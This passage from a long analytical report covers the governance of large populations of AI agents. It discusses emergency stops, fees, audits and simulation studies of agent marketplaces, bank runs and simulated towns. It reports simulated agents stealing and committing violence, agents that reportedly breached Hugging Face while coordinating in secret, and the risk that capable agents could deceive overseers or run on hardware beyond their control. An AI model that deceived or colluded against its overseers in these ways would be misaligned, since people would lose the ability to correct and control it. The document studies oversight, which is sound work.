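Dividing the market would not by itself stop a crash from spreading. On 6 May 2010, traders bought cheap futures in Chicago and sold the matching shares in New York, which carried the fall from one market to the other within minutes. If the same firms could trade in both of Brunnermeier's venues, prices in the slow one would follow the fast one down. A slow market can also disrupt faster ones, as in August 2015, when the delayed manual opening in New York left them without the prices they relied on. A separate venue could keep basic trading going after a shutdown, but it would need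 its own sources of prices and strict limits on trading between the two venues.

### Designing a stop for AI agents

To set up an emergency stop for a marketplace of AI agents, an operator would first have to choose a trigger. If the software checked an indicator every minute, or 1,440 times a day, and gave a false alarm once in 10,000 checks, it would stop the marketplace needlessly about once a week. A stricter trigger would cause fewer false alarms but react later to real trouble. Researchers have started to compare such triggers in simulated populations of agents.

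Agents could also set off the trigger on purpose. If $1,000 worth of useless requests can stop the marketplace and make a rival miss a $50,000 order, somebody will probably try it. A trigger that counts how many separate owners report failures would be harder to set off falsely than one that counts requests, as long as the operator can verify who the owners are.

An emergency stop also needs a defined scope. During the flash crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares while other exchanges carried on. Euromoney's *FX comment* describes the regulators' early view that this mismatch had made the crash worse, though their final report gave it less weight. Agents locked out of one marketplace could likewise move to another and overload it. If the fault lies in one model, its provider could stop only the agents that use it, wherever they are.

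The right length for a stop depends on what has to happen during it. Five seconds was enough for trading software to reset in 2010, but five minutes was too short for share prices to settle in 2015. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o. A stop that ends before the repair is finished lets the faulty agents start again, while a day-long stop could ruin businesses that depend on the marketplace.

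Some activity may have to continue during an emergency stop. CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* describes how overnight trading in American share futures stays open after prices have moved by 7%, but nobody can trade beyond that limit. A marketplace could similarly let agents complete or cancel existing orders but not place new ones. Tomašev and colleagues would halt only "non-essential" activity, so somebody would have to decide in advance what is essential, and every owner would want their own agents' activity to qualify.

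Restarting can cause a second failure because requests pile up during the stop. A service that can answer 100 requests per second and normally receives 95 needs 19 minutes to catch up after a one-minute stop, even if no agent sends a request twice. The operator could readmit a random tenth of the owners first and the rest only if the indicator stayed normal, but the owners readmitted first would have first choice of whatever was for sale.

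## Experiments with levers on populations of AI agents

Researchers have begun to test taxes, audits, caps and emergency stops on simulated populations of AI agents. Some simulations use scripted agents, which follow fixed rules that a programmer wrote. In others, a language model chooses each agent's actions. The difference matters because a scripted agent can respond to a lever only in ways that its rules specify.

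### Taxes, audits and breakers on scripted agents

In *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, Aiersilan and Savitt (2026) built a simulator called SWARM and used it to test several of the levers that Tomašev and colleagues had proposed. Each population had five to ten scripted agents, some honest and others opportunistic, deceptive or hostile. The agents proposed deals to one another over 20 periods of 15 steps each. Aiersilan and Savitt ran each simulation five times with different random seeds, which are the starting values for the software's random choices.

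SWARM estimates how likely each deal is to be beneficial, using signs such as completed work and the number of corrections it needed. A deal that is 70% likely to be beneficial has a toxicity of 0.3. SWARM measures safety by the average toxicity of accepted deals, where lower is safer. Its measure of welfare is in effect the agents' combined earnings.

The main result compares a population without rules to one with a 10% tax, audits of a quarter of all deals, fast-fading reputations and a breaker that froze any agent whose toxicity passed 0.35. Toxicity averaged 0.300 in both, but welfare was 40% lower under the strict rules, at 108.5 instead of 181.4. This comparison is weak evidence about the effects of the rules, because the strict population also had an extra opportunist and an extra hostile agent, and its deals had larger gains and harms. The sweeps are better evidence, since they changed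 one lever at a time and kept the rest of the strict setup the same.

| Lever | Setting | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on deals | None | 0.294 | 136.2 |
| | 10% | 0.300 | 108.5 |
| | 30% | 0.313 | 72.4 |
| Share of deals audited | None | 0.299 | 111.9 |
| | 50% | 0.300 | 106.7 |
| Toxicity that triggers the breaker | 0.20 | 0.335 | 38.2 |
| | 0.35 | 0.300 | 108.5 |
| | 0.50 | 0.333 | 143.9 |
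| | 0.80 | 0.327 | 147.0 |

The tax made the agents poorer without making their deals safer, and audits had little effect. The breaker reduced toxicity at only one of its five settings. At a threshold of 0.20, welfare was about three-quarters lower than at the loosest setting, and toxicity was slightly higher. Aiersilan and Savitt's figures therefore show a small loss of safety, although they write that low thresholds bring minimal safety gains. A likely reason is that 0.20 is below the average toxicity of an ordinary deal, so the breaker would have frozen honest agents along with harmful ones.

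### Why charging for harm changed nothing

Another sweep varied how much agents paid for the harm their deals did to others. Welfare fell from +262 when they paid nothing to −67 when each paid the full cost. Toxicity stayed at 0.315 throughout.

The payoffs explain the fall. With a toxicity of 0.315, an average deal has a 68.5% chance of earning its two parties 2 units in total and a 31.5% chance of losing them 1, so their expected gain is about 1.06 units. It also does an average of 0.63 units of harm to others. If each party pays for all of that harm, together they pay 1.26 units, more than the deal earns them. Agents that could adapt would refuse such deals or do better work, but the scripted agents kept making the same deals and paying the charge.

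The collapse is also exaggerated because two parties each pay for all the harm, which counts it twice. When each pays half, the total charge equals the harm, and welfare is +97. The deals were the same when the agents paid nothing and the simulator reported +262, so +97 is also a fair estimate of what the population was worth in that case to everyone, including the people it harmed.

The theory of such taxes assumes that people who pay more will do less harm, but an experiment on a population that cannot react does not test that assumption. In a companion simulation with the full charge, Aiersilan and Savitt let the standard for accepting a deal adapt, and toxicity fell by 34% while welfare rose by 137%. They also connected a few language models to SWARM. GPT-4o Mini, for example, turned down about 73 of 80 possible trades in a market with deceptive sellers. These tests showed that SWARM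 can score a language model's behaviour, but they did not repeat the sweeps.

### Which levers stop investors from selling together

Scripts are less of a drawback where real systems also follow fixed rules, as much investment software does. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, modelled AI agents that manage ordinary people's savings. Each agent forms a view of the market, chooses shares, checks its risk and trades. The simulation uses no language models, but the agents' views are about as similar to one another as researchers have found real models' views to be. Share prices follow the actual daily returns of 20 large American companies between 1990 and 2022, plus the effect of the agents' trading.

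Kohli measured how far that trading pushed the whole market down over five days in the worst 1% of cases. The loss was about 1.4% when agents managed 5% of the market. The table shows how this loss changed under different levers.

| Change | Effect on the worst-case fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular AI models instead of one dominant model | No measurable effect |
| Much more personalised advice | 6% larger |
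| Strong random noise in each agent's views | 12% larger |
| Spreading each trade over five days | 24% smaller |
| Giving agents different risk settings | 52% smaller |
| Capping the agents' total trading on busy days | 27% to 59% smaller |
| Slower trades, different risk settings and a moderate cap together | 63% smaller |

Using more AI models did not help because an agent's views mostly lead it to move money between shares, buying one company's and selling another's. The whole market falls when many agents reduce all their holdings at once, which happens when the same risk rule triggers for them.

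Suppose 1,000 agents each sell $1 million of shares when a measure of market volatility reaches 20%. Together they sell $1 billion in a day. If their trigger points are instead spread evenly between 15% and 25%, a rise in volatility from 19% to 21% causes only about 200 of them to sell, for a total of about $200 million.

The strictest cap was the most effective single lever, but it restricted trading on 54% of days. When combined with slower trades and varied settings, the moderate cap applied on only 0.7% of days, because those two levers had already prevented most of the rushes.

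Variety among models did help when only one of them received false information. Kohli gave false bad news to the agents running on one model. The market fell by 1.05% when that model ran 80% of the agents, and by 0.19% when it was one of ten models with equal shares. When the false news reached every model, variety made no difference. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) therefore recommends using different models and limiting trades to defend against an attacker who manipulates a shared model.

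Adding agents does not make up for a lack of variety among them. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of language-model traders, separates the traders' errors into a part that averages out and a part they share. If the average correlation between two agents' errors is 0.3, the variance of the group's average error cannot fall below 30% of a single agent's, however many agents there are.

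Kohli also replayed past crises in the model. With agents managing 10% of the market, the fall in share prices in 2020 would have been about 8.6 percentage points deeper, or 2.5 points deeper with all three levers combined. In 2008 the low point would have been slightly higher, because the agents sold early and bought back before prices reached the bottom. The model leaves out professional traders who might anticipate the agents' sales. Its agents do not anticipate the cap either, so it could not show the rush to sell that sometimes precedes a trading halt.

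### Bank runs among language models

In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) tested seven language models in a simulator called FRAIL. They ran each model five times in each of three financial games, with copies of that model in all the roles.

In the bank-run game, 15 depositors decide over 12 rounds whether to leave their money in a bank. The bank can pay everyone who waits, but it has to sell assets at a discount to meet early withdrawals. If it sells an asset for 70% of its final value, for example, it gives up $1.43 of later income for every $1 it pays out now, which leaves less for the depositors who stay. In the debt game, eight lenders decide whether to renew their loans to a borrower whose own income arrives later. In the crowdfunding game, a project goes ahead only if at least 14 of 15 backers pledge money.

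77% of the banks failed and 83% of the borrowers defaulted, even though nobody told the models to cause trouble. Only 23% of the crowdfunding projects failed, because a backer who waits does no immediate damage. A model that did well in one game could do badly in another. For example, the bank survived all five runs when DeepSeek played the depositors, but the borrower defaulted in all five when it played the lenders.

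Fu and colleagues then tried three schemes that let participants promise to stay, and the simulator enforced every promise. In the first, the bank, borrower or project founder offers to pay participants who commit. In the second, that party asks for unpaid commitments, which participants can end with one round's notice. In the third, participants form their own coalition, see how much its members have committed, and can vote to tell outsiders.

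| Share of runs that failed | No scheme | Paid commitments | Unpaid commitments | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 77% | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Debt | 83% | 49% | 37% | 43% |
| Crowdfunding | 23% | 3% | 14% | 14% |

Payment worked less well in the bank-run and debt games because promised payments are debts that weaken the bank's finances, so it makes fewer offers. Depositors committed an average of 8.9 units under the paid scheme, 10.2 under the unpaid one and 11.9 in coalitions.

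The timing of commitments matters. If eight of 15 depositors are committed to staying and cannot withdraw, at most seven can. If the bank can survive seven withdrawals, nobody has a reason to run. But if several depositors leave before the commitments are made, the bank has already sold assets cheaply, and eight commitments may no longer be enough. In the debt game without a scheme, 26 of the 29 defaults happened before the borrower's first income arrived.

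Runs succeeded 82% of the time when participants had committed more than 45% of the money within three rounds, and 37% of the time when they had committed 10% or less. This could be partly because some groups were more trusting to begin with. The schemes also worked partly because the simulator did not let committed money leave. But depositors who had not committed were also less inclined to withdraw when others could form coalitions. Their stated chance of withdrawing stayed near 20%, whereas without a scheme it rose towards 53%.

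The averages combine very different results from different models. Coalitions saved the bank in only one of ten runs with the two GPT models, but in all 25 runs with the other five. Fu and colleagues also chose conditions under which the participants' decisions would determine whether the bank survived, so the failure rates are not forecasts for real banks.

### Blocking crimes and punishing them

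The company Emergence AI built Emergence World, a simulated town with rules but no enforcement. Its agents could talk, work and vote, but also punch, intimidate, steal and set fire to buildings. According to Hyland-Wood and colleagues, five towns started out the same and ran for up to 15 simulated days with different models. All ten agents in the Grok town died within four days amid extreme violence. All ten also died in the GPT-5-mini town, though there was little violence. Nobody died in the Gemini town, which was very violent. Each model had only one run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

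Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested what enforcement would change, using their own technology, CoordX, which keeps a shared record of signed actions and can block any action that breaks an agreed rule. Emergence AI had not published its software, so they built a smaller version, CoordX World, from its prompts and records. They ran it 79 times, each time with ten Grok agents for two or three simulated days. They registered their predictions in advance and published every run, which is important because they were testing technology they had designed.

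In the 18 runs where CoordX refused every crime, it blocked 341 attempts and no crime took place. This result was certain if the software worked. A more informative result came from one run with a limited allowance for each type of crime, in which the agents used up the allowance for intimidation and turned to punching. Agents could still insult or mislead one another, but nobody measured this. Signing every action without enforcing any rule made no clear difference to crime.

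Punishment worked less well. At first, agents could report a crime only at the police station, and few did. When they could report from anywhere, they reported about a third of crimes. The shared record proved 92% of the reports, while witnesses alone proved 42%. Runs with the record had 118 crimes, and runs without it had 154. The prompts also told the agents how certain proof was, so the warning may explain the lower number as much as the record does.

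Most of these crimes came from one agent, Anchor, which was instructed in its profile to create conflict. Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and an offender typically committed another crime within an hour of being punished. The other nine agents responded to some extent, committing 11 crimes when proof was certain and 28 when it depended on witnesses.

The punishments were also too weak to test deterrence properly. An agent gained 80 points of influence from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report of it was proven. With a third of crimes reported and every report proven, the expected penalty was only about 69 points, so agents still gained from crime on average. Agents would have had to report at least 38% of crimes to change that. Penalizing whoever wrote Anchor's profile might also have worked better than penalizing Anchor, because that person could have rewritten the profile.

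The last experiment divided the agents among three organisations. In some runs, one organisation, the host, checked everyone's actions and kept the only record. An honest host prevented all crime. The researchers also scripted a host to cheat. It let its own agents commit 71 crimes, rejected all 42 complaints about them and upheld 55 false accusations against other organisations' agents. When every organisation checked the shared record for itself, the same cheating achieved nothing.

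This supports the worry of Tomašev and colleagues that somebody could capture the tools for controlling agents. But with the shared record, an action needed the approval of every organisation except the one whose agent took it, so a single organisation could have vetoed harmless actions by its rivals. The experiment did not test this weakness.

### How many committed agents it takes to change a convention

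A public body could also try to steer a population by adding its own agents that always behave in the desired way. The mathematical work on leaders and followers assumes that the designer knows how followers will react. Researchers have started to measure these reactions in language models.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) reports experiments on populations of language-model agents, usually 24 per population. Two agents at a time played a game in which each chose a name from a list and scored points if their choices matched. Each agent remembered only its last few rounds. Each population soon settled on one name as its convention. The researchers then added agents committed to a different name and looked for the tipping threshold, the share of committed agents at which everyone else switches.

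An earlier experiment with people had found a threshold of 25%. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) reports thresholds from 2% to 67% among language models.

The threshold depends heavily on which convention is already in place. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied four small open-weight models and calculated thresholds for very large populations. In one DeepSeek population, committed agents making up 3% of the population were enough to replace one word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. For another pair of words, the population switched without any committed agents, and no number of them could reverse the switch. Neither word in a pair earned more points than the other, so the differences came from how the model responded to the game.

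The threshold also depends on population size. In small populations it can vary a lot from one run to the next, and as the population grows it may rise or fall before settling at a stable value. A threshold measured with 24 agents may therefore be wrong for 24,000.

Passaro and colleagues studied populations of up to 100,000 agents in which each agent interacts only with certain others. Live models would have been too expensive, so the agents used tables of how often four language models had made each choice. In the most uneven network of 10,000 agents, the median threshold for tipping the convention was 16% when the committed agents were placed at random, 3% when they had the most connections, and 35% when they had the fewest. For most of the models, such networks were easier to tip than populations in which any two agents could meet, so a test without a realistic network may make a convention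 look safer than it is.

When the threshold is low, a few committed agents can change a convention, whether they belong to an operator correcting a bad one or an outsider replacing a good one. An operator who relies on committed agents therefore also has to limit who else can add agents in large numbers, which again requires a way to identify owners.

Adding more steering agents does not always help. Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, analysed a mathematical model of people who copy their more successful neighbours. Bots in the network, which are not language models, reward cooperation and punish selfishness. In one example, where everyone has four neighbours and a person who cooperates gives up 29% of what the other person gains, cooperation becomes more common than selfishness only once bots make up about 5% of the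 network. Cooperation peaks when bots make up roughly 40 to 50% of the network. With more bots than that, cooperative people have too few human neighbours to copy them.

All these populations had simple choices to make. An agent that has to choose between honest reporting and a profitable lie may be harder to steer than one choosing between two equally good words. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) uses simple scripted agents because assessments it cites found that language models behave inconsistently in social simulations.

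### What agrees, and what short simulations miss

Across these studies, restricting what agents could do worked more reliably than penalising bad behaviour. Blocking crimes, locking deposits and slowing trades all reduced harm, while taxes, audits and sanctions did little. But the design of the experiments favoured restrictions. The simulators enforced every restriction perfectly, and the agents had no other marketplace to go to. The agents that faced taxes and audits could not change their behaviour, and the one that received most of the sanctions had instructions to cause conflict.

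The results also depended heavily on the model. The two GPT models gained little from coalitions that rescued almost every bank run by other models, and tipping thresholds varied just as widely between models. An operator could not safely reuse a setting on a model's successor without testing it again.

Chance can strongly affect the results of a small number of runs. If a scheme succeeds in five runs out of five, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Runs under the same rules can also differ greatly. In one set of five CoordX runs, the software refused 93 crimes in one run and between 4 and 14 in each of the others.

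Short runs can miss slow damage. In the earlier fishery example, the fleet caught its full quota for 19 years before the stock ran out, so a 12-year test would have shown nothing wrong. A run of two or three simulated days also gives owners no time to rewrite their agents' instructions, open new accounts or move elsewhere. Lee and colleagues warn that rules can also fail as a population grows, for example when agents learn to get around a turn-taking rule by flooding the channel with messages.

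None of these experiments measured how much language-model agents reduce their activity when a fee rises, or how quickly. An operator needs both numbers to set a fee, and could get a first estimate by charging randomly chosen owners slightly different fees for several months, long enough for the owners to adjust.

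## When coarse control still counts as human direction

A fee could change the behaviour of a million AI agents exactly as predicted without putting people in charge, for instance if nobody could change what the fee was meant to achieve. When philosophers have studied what it takes for people to be in charge, they have mostly considered single machines, especially weapons.

### Conditions written for one machine

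The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over weapons that can choose and attack targets on their own. Some critics want a person to approve every attack. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued that people can be in control without approving each one, and proposed two conditions for such control.

They called one of them *tracking*. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, so that it would have acted differently if those reasons or the facts had been different. Good results alone don't show this. In one of their examples, a program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by looking for snow in the background. It gave the right answers, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

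The other condition, *tracing*, requires at least one person who designed or used the system to both understand what it can do and realise that others may hold them responsible for it. If the programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do, nobody meets the condition.

Tracking carries over to a population if it applies to the population's overall behaviour. A marketplace operator can't make every agent respond to worries about congestion, but can use a fee to make total traffic respond. But a coarse lever responds to very few reasons. A flat fee, for example, charges the same for a hospital's booking as for spam. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest changing the surroundings so that hard cases come up less often. Separate lanes would do this for driverless cars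 that can't deal safely with cyclists. A separate queue for hospitals would do the same in the marketplace, if somebody checked that only hospitals used it.

Tracing is harder to apply to a population of agents, because nobody designed the population or can reliably predict its behavior from its parts. When 200 agents clutter a shared database with notes, each owner may understand their own agent perfectly, but none of them is responsible for the total. The best candidate for responsibility is whoever could have charged for the notes and didn't. That person can't understand every agent, but could know how a charge affects the whole population and the limits of that knowledge. Requiring only this knowledge makes the condition weaker than the original.

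### Control as choosing goals and reaching them

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines people as in control if they can choose realistic goals and reliably reach them, as long as success is not "a foregone conclusion". Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, since it would happen anyway. This definition doesn't require anyone to control an AI. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it, as when AI-generated fake evidence swamps the courts.

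On this account, people need to be able to set goals and replace them. They also need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and a wide enough range of responses (Ashby's "variety") to deal with what happens. The goals of those who do the work must also fit the overall goal well enough. Chin and colleagues add that whoever decides needs a good model of the surroundings, but they base this on Conant and Ashby's theorem, which proves much less.

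Someone can also control a system at one level without controlling its details. A delivery company sets routes and bonuses, while the driver decides how to drive the truck. A shepherd moves the flock without controlling each sheep. Chin and colleagues use such cases to answer social theorists who think outsiders can only "perturb" a complex system. Someone who knows how a system responds, and can reliably bring it closer to a goal, is in control of it, though imperfectly. This seems right, but both cases are easy because the driver agreed to the job and can lose it, and the sheep don't study how the dog herds them.

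The two accounts have different gaps. Under Chin and colleagues' account, a secretive official who got everything he wanted would be in control even if he never accepted responsibility for any of it. Tracking and tracing don't require people to be able to drop a goal that no longer makes sense, as with Chin and colleagues' example of a tourist who refuses to leave a blocked road, misses the flight and loses the whole holiday.

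Together, the accounts give five conditions for saying that the people who hold a coarse lever are directing a population. An operator or a critic could test each one.

| Condition | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The outcome would have been different if people had chosen differently | Charge randomly chosen owners a different fee and compare their traffic |
| People choose the target and can replace it | Find out who last changed it and how long a new one would take |
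| Outsiders can check the indicator | Have an auditor measure waiting times without using the operator's or the agents' data |
| People can afford to move the lever | Move it a little on a regular schedule and record the losses |
| The holder answers to those affected | See whether they can get reasons, win an appeal or replace the holder |

The last condition is stricter than tracing, which requires only that a responsible person exists. All five conditions are matters of degree, and an operator might meet them when controlling congestion but not when controlling fraud.

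### A lever that nobody dares to move

Raising a new marketplace's fee from "low" to "high" might cost the owners of agents $1 million in lost business. If agents there order medicine for half the country's pharmacies five years later, the same increase would reduce traffic just as well but cost the owners $300 million.

Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, and only what it will do helps against a disturbance. If the operator would never move the lever off "low", only one of its four settings counts. By Ashby's arithmetic, 64 kinds of disturbance then lead to at least 64 different outcomes, rather than at least 16.

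Leaving a lever alone can still be a decision. An operator who won't spend $300 million to prevent congestion that would likely cost $50 million at worst is directing the marketplace sensibly. That isn't true if the congestion would cost $2 billion and the operator still wouldn't act because people would blame it for charging a fee but not for the congestion. In 1989, Canada's fisheries minister had the power to cut the cod quota but set it at nearly twice what the scientists advised.

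The two kinds of inaction look the same from outside, but an operator can make them easier to tell apart by announcing in advance how much harm would justify the higher fee. Regular small increases would also help, since owners who expect them have a reason to keep alternatives ready, which makes a large increase less disruptive.

### A lever set on the agents' advice

Officials might instead be willing to move the fee, but ask an AI adviser where to set it. The adviser runs on the same model as most of the agents that pay the fee. Whether the officials are still in control depends on whether they would notice bad advice. Following the adviser 98 times out of 100 doesn't show that they have lost control, because the advice may have been good.

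A separate team could test whether the officials are really making decisions by slipping 20 deliberately harmful recommendations in among the real ones and blocking any approved ones before they take effect. Officials who rejected 18 of them would clearly be making decisions. If they approved 18, their sign-off would give them very little control, and the outcome would depend on the adviser's goals and mistakes.

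This test catches only the kinds of error the team can think of. Advice that always recommended a slightly too low fee might pass. The officials could also write down their own choice before seeing the advice, at least for a random sample of decisions, and look for a consistent gap between the two. A second adviser built on another model would help somewhat, although different models often make the same mistakes. If agents come to predict the authorities better than the authorities can predict them, which Brunnermeier calls asymmetric understanding, giving advice is an obvious way for them to use that advantage.

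Advice can also change the target. Chin and colleagues give the example of governments whose strategic goals may shift because they rely on AI recommendations about whether to use force. In the marketplace, an adviser might keep reporting that waiting times can't fall below two seconds, and officials might eventually give up on their one-second target. The report could be true, but officials would need independent evidence before changing the target.

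Ignoring the governed would be a mistake. Inshore fishers questioned the official view of the cod stock before scientists revised it. But the fishers were people with a stake in the result, and nobody had asked them to set the quota.

### The argument from precedent

Much of the hope for coarse levers rests on the argument that people can steer populations of AI agents because societies have steered other systems that nobody understood in detail. The argument also depends on AI populations resembling those systems in the ways that matter.

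An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute supports part of the premise about history. It describes markets, bureaucracies and democracies as "social technologies" that let millions of people coordinate through drastically simplified pictures of the world, such as prices and official statistics. However, using an opaque system is easier than steering it, and nobody chooses where a market as a whole ends up. The essay adds that these systems can seem monstrous to people harmed by the power they create. It is safer to claim only that societies have steered some opaque systems towards some targets, usually after serious failures.

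The premise about similarity also has some support. Like households and firms, the owners of agents have different aims, know things that no central body knows, and care about costs. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay goes further, comparing large AI models themselves to social technologies such as markets and bureaucracies. It calls seeing them as emerging self-motivated agents a category error. If so, regulators would have less reason to fear that agents will scheme against them. But agents can be hard to direct even without motives of their own. The agents that breached Hugging Face coordinated in secret, whether or not they had such motives.

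Even if both premises are true, they show only that steering is possible. The precedents include Britain's money targets and the northern cod.

### Speed and capability

One objection to the comparison is that agents can change much faster than people. According to the data-rate theorem, a lever with few settings can't contain a problem that grows too much between decisions.

The usual reply is that people can choose a rule and let software apply it, as engineers did with internet congestion, rather than make every adjustment themselves. People are still directing the system if they can change the rule in time. If agents learn to get around each new rule in two weeks and a board revises it every six, the rule works only a third of the time. The board could meet more often or slow the agents down, though that would make them less useful.

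Central banks and fishery managers dealt with people who were about as clever as they were. AI agents more capable than the officials overseeing them might find gaps in a rule faster than anyone could close them, or persuade the officials to change it.

Governments already regulate companies that know far more about their own business than regulators do, and regulators will have AI too. Some levers also work without outwitting anyone, since a provider can withdraw a model without predicting what its agents would have done next. These arguments are fairly strong when agents are merely better at trading or finding loopholes. They are much weaker if agents can deceive the officials in charge or keep running on hardware those officials don't control.

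### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, raise an objection that would hold even if every lever worked. They argue that institutions have served people partly because the institutions needed them. A government needs workers to tax and soldiers to fight, and a company needs staff and customers, so people can put pressure on them by striking, leaving or refusing to buy.

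As AI replaces human work and thought, institutions have less reason to serve people, and voting and consumer choice have less influence. This can happen without any AI seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues expect losses of human influence in the economy, culture and politics to reinforce one another until people can't reverse them.

Suppose a government gets $60 of every $100 of its revenue from taxes on wages. A strike by half of all workers costs it $30. If AI later does most of the work and taxes on wages bring in only $10, the same strike costs $5. Past levers may have served people because governments depended on their work, so precedent doesn't show that levers will still serve people once that dependence shrinks. A fee could steer a population of agents perfectly, but for the benefit of the few people who own them.

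Jedlička (2026) replies in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes things worse. People notice what is happening to them, argue about what it means and organise against it, so the trend may stop, split or reverse. Expectations alone can change events, as in a bank run.

This is a good reason to doubt a smooth slide into powerlessness. But opposition needs leverage, which Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose. In the tax example, a strike does six times as much damage before the change as after it. Jedlička's reply therefore works best for the early years, while institutions still need people. Jedlička also acknowledges that the conflict itself could do great harm.

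*preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions Kulveit and colleagues' assumption that institutions today serve people well enough for corrective feedback to work. If institutions don't, people have less to lose than the argument implies, but remedies that depend on those institutions also look less promising.

Oil-rich states are a partial test, because a government funded by oil has less need of its people's taxes. In 2001, Michael Ross found that oil wealth tended to hold back democracy. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no such effect. Norway was a democracy before it discovered oil and has remained one. Rights may therefore outlast the dependence that helped people win them, although oil states still need people for almost everything else.

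### Cultivating a system or aiming it

In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1974) doubted that even well-meaning authorities could direct a complex society to results of their choosing. A physicist can often use averages instead of facts about each gas molecule. But the result in a market also depends on how particular people are connected and what each of them knows, and no observer can collect all that information.

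Hayek thought science could still predict general patterns. Someone who knows the rules of a ball game can say what kinds of moves to expect, but predicting the result would require knowing the state of each player's attention, heart and muscles at every moment. He concluded that policymakers should stop trying to shape society as a craftsman shapes an object, and should instead provide good conditions for growth, as a gardener does.

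He also warned that people treat whatever they can measure as important. Suppose a marketplace has a target of one second for the average wait. If one request in ten takes five seconds and the rest take half a second, the average is 0.95 seconds, so the marketplace meets its target, yet all the slow requests could come from small businesses.

There are cases on the other side. Chin and colleagues cite the Apollo programme. The United States set out to put a man on the moon and succeeded, with up to 400,000 people working on it. Law & Liberty's *Knowledge’s Limits and a Nobel Economist’s Humility* describes how post-war governments seemed able to steer their economies towards very precise goals. Confidence in that ability weakened from the late 1960s, when unemployment and inflation began to rise together.

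Apollo is a poor model for a population of agents, because one government paid for it and everyone could see whether it had worked. In *Control*, Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, similarly distinguishes an organisation, which is supposed to have a clear objective, from a society, whose members want different things. He also describes Cybersyn, Chile's attempt in the early 1970s to run its economy from a central computing hub. The project couldn't gather enough data even to monitor the economy.

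Inflation targeting falls between tending a garden and planning a moon landing. A central bank that aims for 2% inflation chooses a definite result for average prices but doesn't set individual prices. This requires much less knowledge than planning production, though Hayek himself blamed policies based on economy-wide totals for the inflation of the 1970s. For AI agents, a limit on congestion or on the share of failed payments would be a similar target. People who choose such a limit and can enforce it are directing the population even if they don't know what each agent will do, just as gardeners direct a garden by deciding what to plant.

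### Who may hold the lever

Hayek feared that people who wrongly believed some power was beneficial would give an authority new ways to coerce others. Mueller objects to picturing society as a ship with one steersman, because many people with conflicting aims steer it. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, protested against arrangements in which "all orders come from above, and none return". Mueller infers that the people being controlled should have some control over the controller.

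Asking people for their opinion is not enough to count as human direction. A companion project to Cybersyn would have put a dial in every Chilean home so people could show how satisfied they were with the government. Mueller asks what officials would have had to do about the readings. The dials would have given citizens power only if officials had to act on them.

A company that updates the model behind millions of agents has a strong lever over them and answers mainly to its investors and customers. Customers can take their business elsewhere, but someone harmed by other people's agents has no business to withdraw. At ICANN, by contrast, participants can at least remove the directors.

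Making the holder answerable can also make the lever harder to use. People who must pay a higher fee or accept a smaller catch notice at once and complain, while those who benefit may not notice for years. Britain handles this problem by dividing the decision. Since 1997 the elected government has set the inflation target, and the Bank of England has set the interest rate. If inflation is more than one percentage point away from the target, the Bank's governor must explain in a public letter what went wrong and what the Bank will do about it.

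A legislature could likewise choose the highest acceptable share of failed payments among AI agents, let an independent body set the fee, and have outside auditors publish the figures. That would make the body answerable to the country's voters, but people abroad whose businesses depended on the same agents would still have no say.
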